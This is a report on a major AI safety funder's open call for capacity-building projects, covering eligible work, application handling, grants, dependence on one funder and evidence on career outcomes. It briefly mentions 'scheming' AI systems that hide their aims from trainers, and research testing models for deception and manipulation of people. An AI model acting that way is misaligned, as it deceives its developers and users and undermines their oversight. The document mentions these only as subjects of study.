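# Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on building capacity to address risks from transformative AI

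## What the call funds and how applications are handled

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Its staff investigate proposals and recommend grants, and the money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In August 2024, staff members Eli Rose and Asya Bergal published *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, an open call for projects that bring people into work on the risks of advanced AI, support those already doing it, or inform public discussion. They call this "capacity-building", meaning building society's capacity to navigate those risks. Direct work, meaning research, engineering and policy work on the risks themselves,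 mostly falls outside the call.

Rose and Bergal use "transformative" for progress in AI that changes human civilization at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. They define it by its consequences, which could be good or bad, rather than by a particular capability or test score. In 2024 they thought such progress was possible in "the coming decades". Two years later, the head of the funder's AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it might come within the next few years.

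Rose and Bergal wrote as members of the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. In March 2026, Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* described the team's remit as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent aimed at preventing unprecedented global catastrophes, with a focus mostly on AI. The team then had 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, and had given away more than $150 million in 2025.

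### The 2021 call and its replacement

The call's predecessor, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Claire Zabel, 2021), focused instead on enlarging the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future. It drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and on longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. It sought proposals for programs for unusually promising people aged 15 to 25, and for projects that would bring good content on these ideas to large audiences. AI safety was one of several subjects it covered. Its made-up examples included a free summer school in Oxford for gifted high school students and a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates.

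A year later, *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (Rose, 2022) reported the outcomes of the 94 applications the team had received. About 24 seemed unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, the team funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to two smaller funds. One was still under evaluation, and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. The grants came to more than $5 million, or at least $200,000 each on average. A relevant application therefore had a better than one-in-three chance of funding from Open Philanthropy itself, though the odds may have changed as the field grew. The present call includes no such count.

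In August 2024, the AI call and a second call replaced the 2021 one. The second, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics*, covers fellowships, courses, conferences and similar programs on biosecurity, forecasting and several other subjects. Applicants whose projects fit the 2021 call but neither of its replacements can use the team's general application.

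The AI call has no age range. Its examples involve law students, economists, software engineers and mid-career professionals, and Rose and Bergal say they want people from fields outside computer science. The 2024 text omits Bergal and Zabel's earlier warning that programs for young people could do harm by putting them in environments where they might have bad experiences, a warning that came with a pointer to a source of advice. It also omits their promise to give a month's notice before closing the form.

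### Eligible projects

Rose and Bergal sort eligible work into four named types and an open category. The first type is training and mentorship programs, which include courses, bootcamps, internships, residencies and fellowships that teach relevant skills or connect newcomers with experienced people. Their examples of past grants are BlueDot's online courses, MATS's research and seminar programs in Berkeley, and ML4Good's bootcamps. Open Philanthropy had already funded several programs in technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and Rose and Bergal welcomed more.

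But they thought other areas might be relatively neglected, and named two: compute governance (steering AI development through the specialized chips it depends on) and information security for frontier models (protecting the most advanced systems from theft and tampering). Their hypothetical proposals include an online course for software engineers who want to move into this kind of security, a summer fellowship that mixes technical research with policy questions, and a two-week bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

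The second type is events, including conferences, debates, retreats and hackathons. The funder had supported few of them by 2024, one being a 2023 alignment workshop in New Orleans that the research organization FAR.AI hosted. It especially wants events that introduce newcomers to experienced professionals, reach an audience new to the subject, bring together people doing a kind of work that has had no meeting point before, or bring together groups that disagree about the risks. Its examples include a conference for people from AI safety and AI ethics, and one where economists would apply their own methods to transformative AI.

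Groups are regular meetups, in person or online, for people who share a city, profession or other connection. The call's one existing example is AI Safety Tokyo. Its hypothetical examples are a reading group for machine-learning engineers in New York, a weekly meeting for mid-career professionals in London and an online group for science communicators.

The fourth type covers resources, media and communications: books, newsletters, websites, documentaries, videos and podcasts. Rose and Bergal want evidence-based discussion, and their examples tend to avoid campaigning. They would consider a documentary series that made thoughtful cases for and against the possibility of "scheming" AI systems, which would hide their real aims from the people training them. They would also consider a book on the world before, during and after transformative AI that covered more than the bad scenarios.

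The last category, "other", includes discussion platforms, co-working spaces, career advising like that of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and almost any other project that would lead more people into this work, support them or spread knowledge of it. Individuals and organizations can apply for part-time or full-time projects, and can request anything from a small personal grant to several years of support. Open Philanthropy advises anyone unsure whether a project fits to apply anyway.

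### Where the limits run

The exclusions are easier to see with concrete proposals.

| Proposal | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat for law students interested in AI risks | In scope | It is one of the authors' own examples of an event |
| General funding for an academic lab's research | Unlikely | Research is direct work |
| Training program hosted by the same lab | Possible | Training is capacity-building, whoever hosts it |
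| Student group at a university | Separate form | University groups have their own application page |
| AI governance fellowship | The funder prefers the AI governance call | That call, now closed, covered fellowships too |

The lab appears twice because what the money pays for matters more than who applies. Rose and Bergal admit that the line between capacity building and direct work "can be fuzzy" and expect many grants to include some direct work.

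It is unclear where to apply for funding for a governance fellowship. Coefficient Giving asks applicants whose project fits another team's call to use that call, and mentions the governance one in particular. But its *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* closed on 25 January 2026. The governance team had decided to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps and less on answering the call. It expected to open other calls but had set no date. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's page for the capacity-building call still directed governance applicants to the closed call, with no instructions for what to do instead. The capacity-building team lists AI governance and policy among its fields, though, so a fellowship would presumably go to that team.

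Picking the wrong form probably does an applicant little harm. Staff may pass a proposal to another team, and they tell the applicant when they do. Coefficient Giving considers the choice between the two August 2024 calls "unlikely to make a difference to the outcome". A separate program offers career development and transition funding to people who want money for their own graduate study or a career change.

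### From form to decision

Applicants start by filling out a single online form about themselves, their organization if they have one, and the activities that need money. There is no deadline, and staff assess proposals as they arrive. Applicants can ask for a quicker answer, but it is not guaranteed.

In 2024 Rose and Bergal expected to make most decisions within 8 weeks, assuming prompt replies to any follow-up questions. In the July 2026 version of the call, the figure is three months, about five weeks longer. Open Philanthropy's page for the call still listed 8 weeks in April 2025, but by March 2026 UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to science faculty, listed three months. The funder therefore made the change between those dates, and it attached no explanation. The rest of the wording hardly changed between 2024 and July 2026, apart from the funder's name and a note that ML4Good's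 bootcamps now take place around the world and not only in Europe.

In July 2026 applications were open "until further notice". It is unconfirmed whether the call has since closed or its text has changed. In September 2026 the funder, Coefficient Giving, launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a separate call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

The capacity-building call does not describe how applications are handled between the form and the decision, but the governance team did describe its own process. Applicants to that team began with an expression of interest that should take an hour at most, and the team aimed to answer within three weeks. Successful applicants then usually wrote a full proposal, which the team expected to take two to six hours. They were to hear within another three weeks whether a staff member would open a grant investigation, during which the two sides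 could still change the plan and settle the budget. Most applicants rejected at the first stage could expect no feedback. The capacity-building team may work differently, but for both teams the decisive step is a grantmaker's investigation.

Coefficient Giving, the funder, says it has recently cut its requirements for investigating and approving grants. A typical grant in this area now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. Investigations are shorter, and some steps that caused delay are gone, especially for proposals clearly above the funding bar. For example, the funder approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

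That is fast, but it is a poor guide to what an unknown applicant should expect. The funder chose the example, the applicant was famous, and the time was counted from a conversation, whereas most applicants submit a form and wait in a queue. The project to speed up grantmaking ran in the spring of 2026, but in July the call still listed a three-month timeline. Perhaps nobody had updated the text, or perhaps the gains went mainly to large grants and existing grantees. The funder's account doesn't include average decision times, which would settle the matter.

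### Money, staff and criteria

The call has no total budget and no minimum or maximum grant. UC Santa Cruz told its faculty that the funder's grants average around $300,000 and vary widely, but gave no source for the figure. In 2021, Bergal said that the outreach call also had no set maximum for annual spending, and that she expected the number of promising applications to be the limit. Rose said much the same in 2022.

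By 2026, Coefficient Giving was short of staff time, which it describes as the main obstacle to doing more. It expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025. The capacity-building team's figures of $150 million and 11 people work out to nearly $14 million per person. A former member of the governance team roughly estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants. The same person recalled that the team had rejected some plausible proposals, or left them waiting too long, because nobody had time to examine them properly. A shortage of staff time is also the most likely reason for the longer wait in the capacity-building call, though the funder has not given this reason.

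A rejection can be hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", in favor of its most important bets. A decision also doesn't necessarily reflect a settled view inside the organization. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that when it was still Open Philanthropy, its AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend, and never decided by majority vote. With fewer people signing off on each grant, it probably matters more which grantmaker picks up an application.

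The capacity-building call gives no selection criteria beyond the preferences in its examples, so its applicants have less to go on than applicants to the governance call, which listed six: a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, their strategic judgment, their awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness, and scale. The first three counted most at the initial stage. For a first grant, the team usually preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year over one or two years. The team said it judged applications "holistically", so the list had no weights or scores.

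In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had rejected for funding argued that the main AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, judge grants by informal and subjective methods. The complaint concerned governance and advocacy grants, not capacity-building. Its main evidence was Open Philanthropy's rejection email, which referred to the group's "political aptitudes" and to a high bar for advocacy organizations but included no score, no benchmark and no indication of how the funder had weighed these considerations. The critic had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges awarded points against a written rubric and the results were public, and wanted AI safety funders to do something similar. Under this proposal, grantmakers could still overrule the score if they wrote down why.

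The critic had an obvious grievance, since the group had run out of money. But the email does support the narrower point that an applicant could not have told from it what a successful proposal would look like. The replies on record come from grantmakers elsewhere, in private exchanges the critic published. One, at the Long-Term Future Fund, doubted that any functional fund has formalized criteria, which is wrong as a general claim, since many foundations publish scoring rubrics. Another had come to think that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate that grantmakers must mostly rely on qualitative best guesses. A third worried that grantees would chase explicit targets, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

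These objections are weaker for capacity-building than for advocacy. A funder can check what jobs the participants in a bootcamp or fellowship hold some years later, but it is much harder to tell what a policy paper or a meeting in Congress achieved. Counting jobs would not show what participants would have done without the program, and organizers could still game the count by admitting people who were already on their way into the field. But it would at least give applicants for funding a standard to aim at, which the present call does not.

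## Who has received the money

The capacity-building team gave away about $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's headline totals are larger because they also cover technical safety research and security. It committed $168 million in total in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The team's figure can't be treated as a share of the wider one, because the team also pays for some work on catastrophic risks other than AI and the wider totals have no breakdown by team. Much of the recent growth has gone to direct work. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab. The $1 billion expected for 2026 therefore doesn't mean that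 spending on courses, fellowships and groups has nearly tripled.

### Grants traceable to the call

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the team's money has gone out through the call, because most of the funder's grant pages give the recipient, sum and purpose but not how the proposal arrived. Rose and Bergal named BlueDot, MATS and ML4Good in the call as past grantees, so the call did not create those organizations.

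At least two awards are labeled as coming from the call. Open Philanthropy recommended $26,675 to Rutgers University for a paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on how quickly AI capabilities might advance. The other award gave the University of Chicago and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative a combined $380,800 for a summer fellowship in which students do independent research on AI and other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The second award's label appears in Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, an aggregator's copy of the funder's text. The Rutgers grant looks much like direct research, which suggests that staff interpret the call's loosely defined scope generously, at least for small sums.

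The two awards total about $407,000, equal to less than 0.3% of what the team gave in 2025. The call's real share is probably much higher, since staff may not label every grant that came in through it. But the larger grants went mostly to organizations that the funder was already supporting before August 2024. Its grant pages mention earlier support for BlueDot in July 2023, MATS in November 2023, and FAR.AI and ML4Good in the spring of 2024.

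### Grants along the pipeline

Open Philanthropy used to pay the organizers of university AI safety groups directly, but it closed that program and handed most of the funding for these groups to Kairos, a young field-building organization. It said it generally likes to move its small-grant programs elsewhere when it can. Kairos then merged Open Philanthropy's program with one of its own to form the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives organizers money and mentorship. Good Ventures lists two early grants to Kairos, one of $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship, and one of $195,000 for general support, which Kairos can spend as it sees fit.

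BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance, has become one of the larger grantees. Open Philanthropy first listed its 2024 grant at about $5 million over two years. According to Good Ventures, the 2025 grant was $25.6 million over three years for general support, which raised the yearly amount from about $2.5 million to about $8.5 million. BlueDot now also offers funding of up to $10,000 to participants, alumni, facilitators and others in its community, and aims to decide in about five working days.

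Bootcamps cost the funder less. ARENA trains people in machine-learning engineering so that they can take technical alignment jobs. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025. ML4Good, which teaches early-career professionals in person, received $140,382 that same month, according to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps*, and $954,911 in June, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*.

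MATS takes people further into research through seminars, a mentor and an independent project in alignment, interpretability or governance. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $3.4 million for MATS's sixth and seventh programs in June 2024, and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists another $2.4 million for them, awarded a month earlier to a different organization. A further $2.3 million covered research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Open Philanthropy apparently first listed this award as $660,000, so sums in its database can grow after publication.

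Smaller research fellowships also received money. Good Ventures lists $1.7 million for a summer fellowship at PIBBSS and $350,000 for one at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, both in spring 2025. The Cambridge group also received a much smaller grant, $42,807, for a bootcamp to teach cybersecurity to students interested in AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy. Rose and Bergal had singled out information security as a neglected subject for training.

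Shared workplaces support people who already have jobs or projects in the field. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for Constellation, an office in Berkeley where people from roughly 20 organizations worked. Some of the funder's staff worked there too, which presumably made it easier for tenants than for outsiders to get to know a grantmaker. Open Philanthropy classified a later grant of $3.2 million for general support under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, not under capacity-building, so the capacity-building team's total may leave out some spending that fits the call's definition.

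The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) received $1.65 million in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, after earlier grants of $739,105 and $821,248. In Toronto, Trajectory Labs received about $250,000 for office space and events.

In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $6.65 million over two years to FAR.AI. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* says the grant is for events, outreach and other programs to build and coordinate AI safety research and governance. Asya Bergal also lists The Curve, a conference that Rachel Weinberg founded, among her team's grantees, but doesn't give an amount.

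The main recipient for careers advice is 80,000 Hours, which also runs a job board and produces videos about AI. Open Philanthropy lists grants to it of $6.65 million for general support and marketing in October 2023, $6.6 million for general support in October 2024, and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. Successif, another career adviser, received $227,000 in June 2025. Open Philanthropy also recommended $653,072 to Tlön to translate and distribute written work on AI safety, other catastrophic risks and effective altruism.

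### Kairos's $50 million

Kairos, which had three staff in January, received the largest known field-building grant of 2026. In September, it announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and called this one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building to date (Kairos, 2026). At $25 million a year, the grant equals about a sixth of the capacity-building team's total giving in 2025. It is about 46 times the two earlier Kairos grants combined.

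Kairos started in mid-2024 and stayed small on purpose, choosing programs that cost little for each extra participant. Its Pathfinder program grew from 15 student organizers a semester to more than 100. SPAR, a research training program that Kairos took over, drew 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the additional applications were weak, though Kairos reports that the number of strong ones also rose.

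In February 2026 Kairos decided to expand much faster. Money had become easier to get, and Kairos had concluded that the field was short of generalists. It had also changed its mind about how long early-career people take to become useful. It once assumed one to three years, which might be too slow if transformative AI is close. It now estimates five to nine months, but only for participants it considers exceptional, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR's case.

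By September Kairos had 12 staff and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. It plans to pay regional organizers to support student groups and to seed new groups at top universities. A new workshops team will build on the Global Challenges Project, a series of short in-person workshops that Kairos took over in 2026. The project had earlier received $441,000, according to Good Ventures. Kairos considers such workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work. It wants to run them for mid-career professionals and people interested in biosecurity, among others.

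Two of the projects would serve other organizations. Some American field-building groups are already piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants. Kairos hopes it will become the default place to look for candidates. People can see everything on their profiles, add to it or opt out. Kairos Labs, an incubator due to open in early 2027, will give hands-on help to founders of new projects, especially non-technical ones.

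The announcement does not break down the budget by program, but salaries can account for only a small part of the money. Even 18 people paid $270,000, the top of the advertised range, would cost under $5 million a year. The rest presumably goes to workshops, student groups, computing for research projects and the new ventures.

Kairos thanks Bergal and her team at Coefficient Giving for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy". This fits the funder's wider practice of encouraging strong grantees to propose bigger budgets. Because the funder helped design the expansion it paid for, Kairos's growth is weak independent evidence that the field needs these particular programs.

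### Dependence on one funder

Few other funders could replace a grant of that size. A rough tally from mid-2026 gives these amounts for AI safety philanthropy:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
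| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

By these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the 2025 total. Some dollars are counted twice, such as those a fund gives through Manifund, an open platform for small grants, but excluding Manifund changes the share by only about one point. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, which has a narrower scope, gives 71%. The table omits a few small funds because their yearly giving is uncertain. Including them would lower the share slightly. The table also excludes government and AI company spending on safety.

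The forecasts imply a share of about 56% in 2026. Most of the change would come from Longview, which advises large donors, and from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Neither is an obvious replacement for the capacity-building team. The OpenAI Foundation's AI program, for instance, focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

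Coefficient Giving provides such a large share of the funding that the kinds of project it turns down or overlooks may struggle to exist. The call excludes little outright, so its gaps appear mainly in which projects get funded in practice. Very small grants are one likely gap. EA Funds argues that a first check of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders don't make grants of that size. Coefficient Giving has made some, including the one to Rutgers, but it is short of staff time and prefers to hand small-grant programs to others.

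Small early grants can matter a lot. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research in 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The fund is now closing. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, less than Kairos's single award. EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with only about $1 million. The new fund typically makes grants of less than $150,000 and takes applications from both individuals and organizations.

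Advocates of restrictions on AI could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. His priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Projects on the welfare of AI systems are a better fit for Macroscopic and one of Longview's funds than for this call. Established grantees can sometimes find a second backer. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000, though this was for testing whether AI models manipulate people, which is direct work rather than capacity building.

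Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to act as technical safety research became more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work in the meantime, and it names that fund and Longview as independent sources of advice for donors. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, is less independent because part of its initial money comes from Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors and is helping organizations grow now so that they can use the money when it comes. Even if its share of the funding then falls, its earlier choices could still largely determine which organizations the new donors find.

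## Effects on careers and cost per person

Coefficient Giving's staff use what they call the multiplier argument to justify spending money on capacity building that could otherwise fund research. In Asya Bergal's version, someone can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. The second option takes little time and adds a whole career, so it nearly doubles what the first person achieves in a lifetime.

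### The two premises

The argument depends on the value of the direct work given up and on how easily one person can change another's career. Suppose a researcher with 30 working years left spends one of them recruiting. To make up for the lost year, the recruiting must raise the chance that an equally able person joins for 30 years by about 3 percentage points, or about 7 if the recruit is half as productive. If the work can matter for only five more years, because transformative AI arrives by then, the required increase is 20 points even for an equally able recruit.

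Bergal's evidence is mostly about the second premise. On the first, she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Her intuition is that many of the people organizations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research are now hiring could found or help lead a capacity-building organization, and would do more good there. When she asked Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, he said he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. He also found it very unclear whether MATS's approach or Redwood's had done more to increase technical safety research.

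When Bergal split her time between technical and capacity-building grants in 2021, she thought the capacity-building team had several times the impact of the technical team, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the gap is smaller and sees much better opportunities in technical grantmaking than there were then, but she still considers capacity-building massively underrated.

One reader of her essay guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI systems at research, and favored putting less effort into the earliest stages of the pipeline. Others replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, and that most of the field's impact comes from something other than research.

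### The funder's 2023 survey

The main evidence that programs change careers is a survey that Bergal's team ran in 2023, after a similar one in 2020. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included AI company employees, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path, and 60 percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

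| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Online AI safety course (AGI Safety Fundamentals) | 5 | 2% |

Bergal points out several biases. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organizations, which were probably more likely to know people they had helped. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of the funder's grantees. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

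Another problem, which is harder to correct, is that nearly everyone in the sample had already entered the field or was close to it. The answers therefore can't show how many members of university groups went on to do something else. Someone who names a group as a major influence may also have been likely to enter the field without it.

The low figures for MATS and the online course are weak evidence about either program today, because the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22, and its first four programs had about 157 alumni, judging by the response rate to a later survey. By early 2026, it had trained 446 fellows. The course was part of the early history of BlueDot, which now has more than 10,000 alumni. Even in 2023, a small program could have changed many of its participants' careers but appeared on few respondents' lists.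 The high figures may also be out of date, since Bergal thinks more people now encounter AI safety directly and fewer come to it through effective altruism.

### What programs report about their graduates

MATS has the best-known placement rate. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organizations in the field. The current placement rate on MATS's website is 75%, for pre-2026 alumni. The newest alumni have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't mean that the program got worse.

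These percentages depend heavily on what counts as working in the field. In a 2024 survey of its first four programs, MATS found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, including 49% who had jobs or internships and 29% who were doing independent research. Only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. If none of the others were doing alignment work, the true share was 36%. That is surely too low, but it shows how much the missing answers could matter.

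A later MATS cohort stayed on for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working on AI safety full-time. A third of the cohort was doing independent research, 22% were pursuing PhDs, only 6% worked at technical safety organizations, and 17% had not found employment. According to an analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, the results from its 123 respondents should be treated as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

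MATS's rate is probably a poor guide to other fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that MATS is unusually prestigious and predicts lower rates for short or remote programs. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 program, and many of those admitted would presumably have been strong job candidates anyway. A program that admits less committed people may place fewer of them but have a larger effect on those it places.

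ARENA reports that six of the 26 people who completed its mid-2026 bootcamp had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. Six more were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of attending. ARENA calls those two cases counterfactual placements, which is premature because neither had yet led to a job. Another 13 people were applying or planning to apply, and one was heading for an adjacent field.

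The previous round, in early 2026, had 29 participants. ARENA reported that four were in hiring processes, one of them thanks to the program, and that 24 were applying or planning to. But ARENA counted both groups at the end of the bootcamp, too early to see most career changes. Its evidence on learning is more informative, though still self-reported. Participants in the mid-2026 round estimated they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn on their own what ARENA taught them in five.

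Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants who now have full-time AI safety jobs, then checked each match by hand. It found about 80, counting only those at organizations it considers mission-aligned. Kairos calls this count conservative and believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of them, partly because many had taken part in no other AI safety program. It does not say how many participants it searched for, so readers can't calculate a placement rate.

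Kairos expects its most promising participants to be useful within five to nine months. It attributes their speed to a greater sense of urgency, and mentions people who dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. If Kairos considers people promising partly because they move quickly, this estimate is somewhat circular.

BlueDot Impact's figures cover far more people. It advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts only full-time AI safety roles, which nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people reached now hold. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot's seven staff are responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers,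 still more than the number of staff. But 80,000 Hours is also a capacity-building grantee, and its calculation leaves out the course facilitators' work and the alumni who will later leave the field.

Better evidence would require a comparison group. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Kairos. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Two reported the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one reported its full cost per outcome.

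Selective programs already have the applicants needed for such a study. About 600 people reached the last stage of MATS's summer 2026 selection, so MATS could compare the later careers of applicants who barely got in with those of applicants who barely missed out. Many who missed out would join another fellowship, though, so the study would partly measure MATS's advantage over other fellowships.

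### Cost per added worker

A funder wants to know what it pays for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field:

**Cost per added worker = cost per participant ÷ (placement rate × share of those placed who would not have entered anyway)**

A hypothetical program spends $50,000 on each of 100 participants and places 80 of them in jobs. If half of those 80 would have done something else without the program, it has added 40 workers for $5 million, or $125,000 each. This figure would be very different under other assumptions.

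| Cost per participant | Placement rate | Would not have entered anyway | Cost per added worker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50,000 | 80% | 50% | $125,000 |
| $50,000 | 80% | 20% | $312,500 |
| $50,000 | 49% | 50% | $204,000 |
| $80,000 | 75% | 50% | $213,000 |

The third column matters most because it is the least certain. Programs can count how many alumni have jobs, but they mostly rely on the alumni to say what would have happened without the program.

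Current costs are only partly public. MATS offers each winter 2027 fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. These total $43,200, up from $27,000 in summer 2026, and exclude housing, food, travel and staff. MATS's full cost per fellow is therefore probably above $50,000 now. MATS may not need to pay the full stipend to attract people, since 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without one.

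ARENA is cheaper because it pays for travel and accommodation but gives no stipend. If its $1.04 million grant from January 2025 covered three rounds of just under 30 people, the cost was about $12,000 per person. At that rate, the mid-2026 round would have cost about $312,000. If the two hiring processes that ARENA takes credit for lead to jobs, and nobody else's career changes, the cost per added worker is $156,000, more than in the $50,000 example. Later placements would lower that figure.

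The formula also leaves out the benefit of speeding people up, which MATS has described as a large part of its impact. In the example, suppose the 40 people who would have entered anyway do so a year sooner. If the other 40 each work for ten years, the program adds 440 years of work, 9% of it from acceleration. If only three years of work matter, the program adds 160 years, 25% of it from acceleration.

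Other omissions make programs look more cost-effective than they are. Research fellowships take experienced researchers' time, and MATS has roughly 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. Recruits may leave valuable work in other fields, such as public health. A graduate who gets a job may also displace another applicant. 80,000 Hours argues that displacement matters less than it seems, because the best candidate for an AI safety job is often much better than the second best, and some jobs go unfilled.

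### One person, four programs

Adding up different programs' placements can also count the same person more than once. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's effective altruism group, and then did the ERA and GovAI fellowships. All four could truthfully list Brewer as a success. If each had spent $30,000 on Brewer, each could report a cost of $30,000 per placement, although together they would have spent $120,000 on one worker.

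Asking what would have happened without each program doesn't solve the problem. If all four steps were necessary, each program gets credit for Brewer's whole career, but if any three would have been enough, none gets any credit, even though together they made the difference. Brewer describes something in between, in which the people in Oxford sped things up by perhaps six months but also led to the first fellowship.

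Economists can divide such credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. Four equally necessary programs would each get a quarter of the credit. But nobody has the information this calculation requires, which is what would have happened under every combination of programs. A shared record of who attended which programs would at least reveal the double counting, and Kairos hopes its Talent Commons database will eventually help track programs' impact.

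### AI Safety Camp and MATS

The same difficulty came up in 2024, when people in the field compared MATS with AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program that cost $600 to $3,000 per participant. The camp's organizers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. They had commissioned outside evaluators, who assumed about 100 participants a year and estimated that 5–10% would become researchers. The middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 to $30,000, and the full range was $6,000 to $60,000.

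One commenter said the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, apparently per participant. Another guessed that MATS cost around $50,000 per participant, which is 17 to 83 times the camp's cost. The gap per added researcher is much smaller, roughly four to ten times, using the illustrative figure of $125,000 for MATS.

MATS replied that the two programs do different jobs. Some people attend the camp first and MATS later, so a funder that dropped MATS because the camp was cheaper could lose researchers who needed both. MATS suggested judging each program by how well it moves people through its own stage, and giving more money to whichever stage is limiting the others. It considered mentorship a tighter limit than money.

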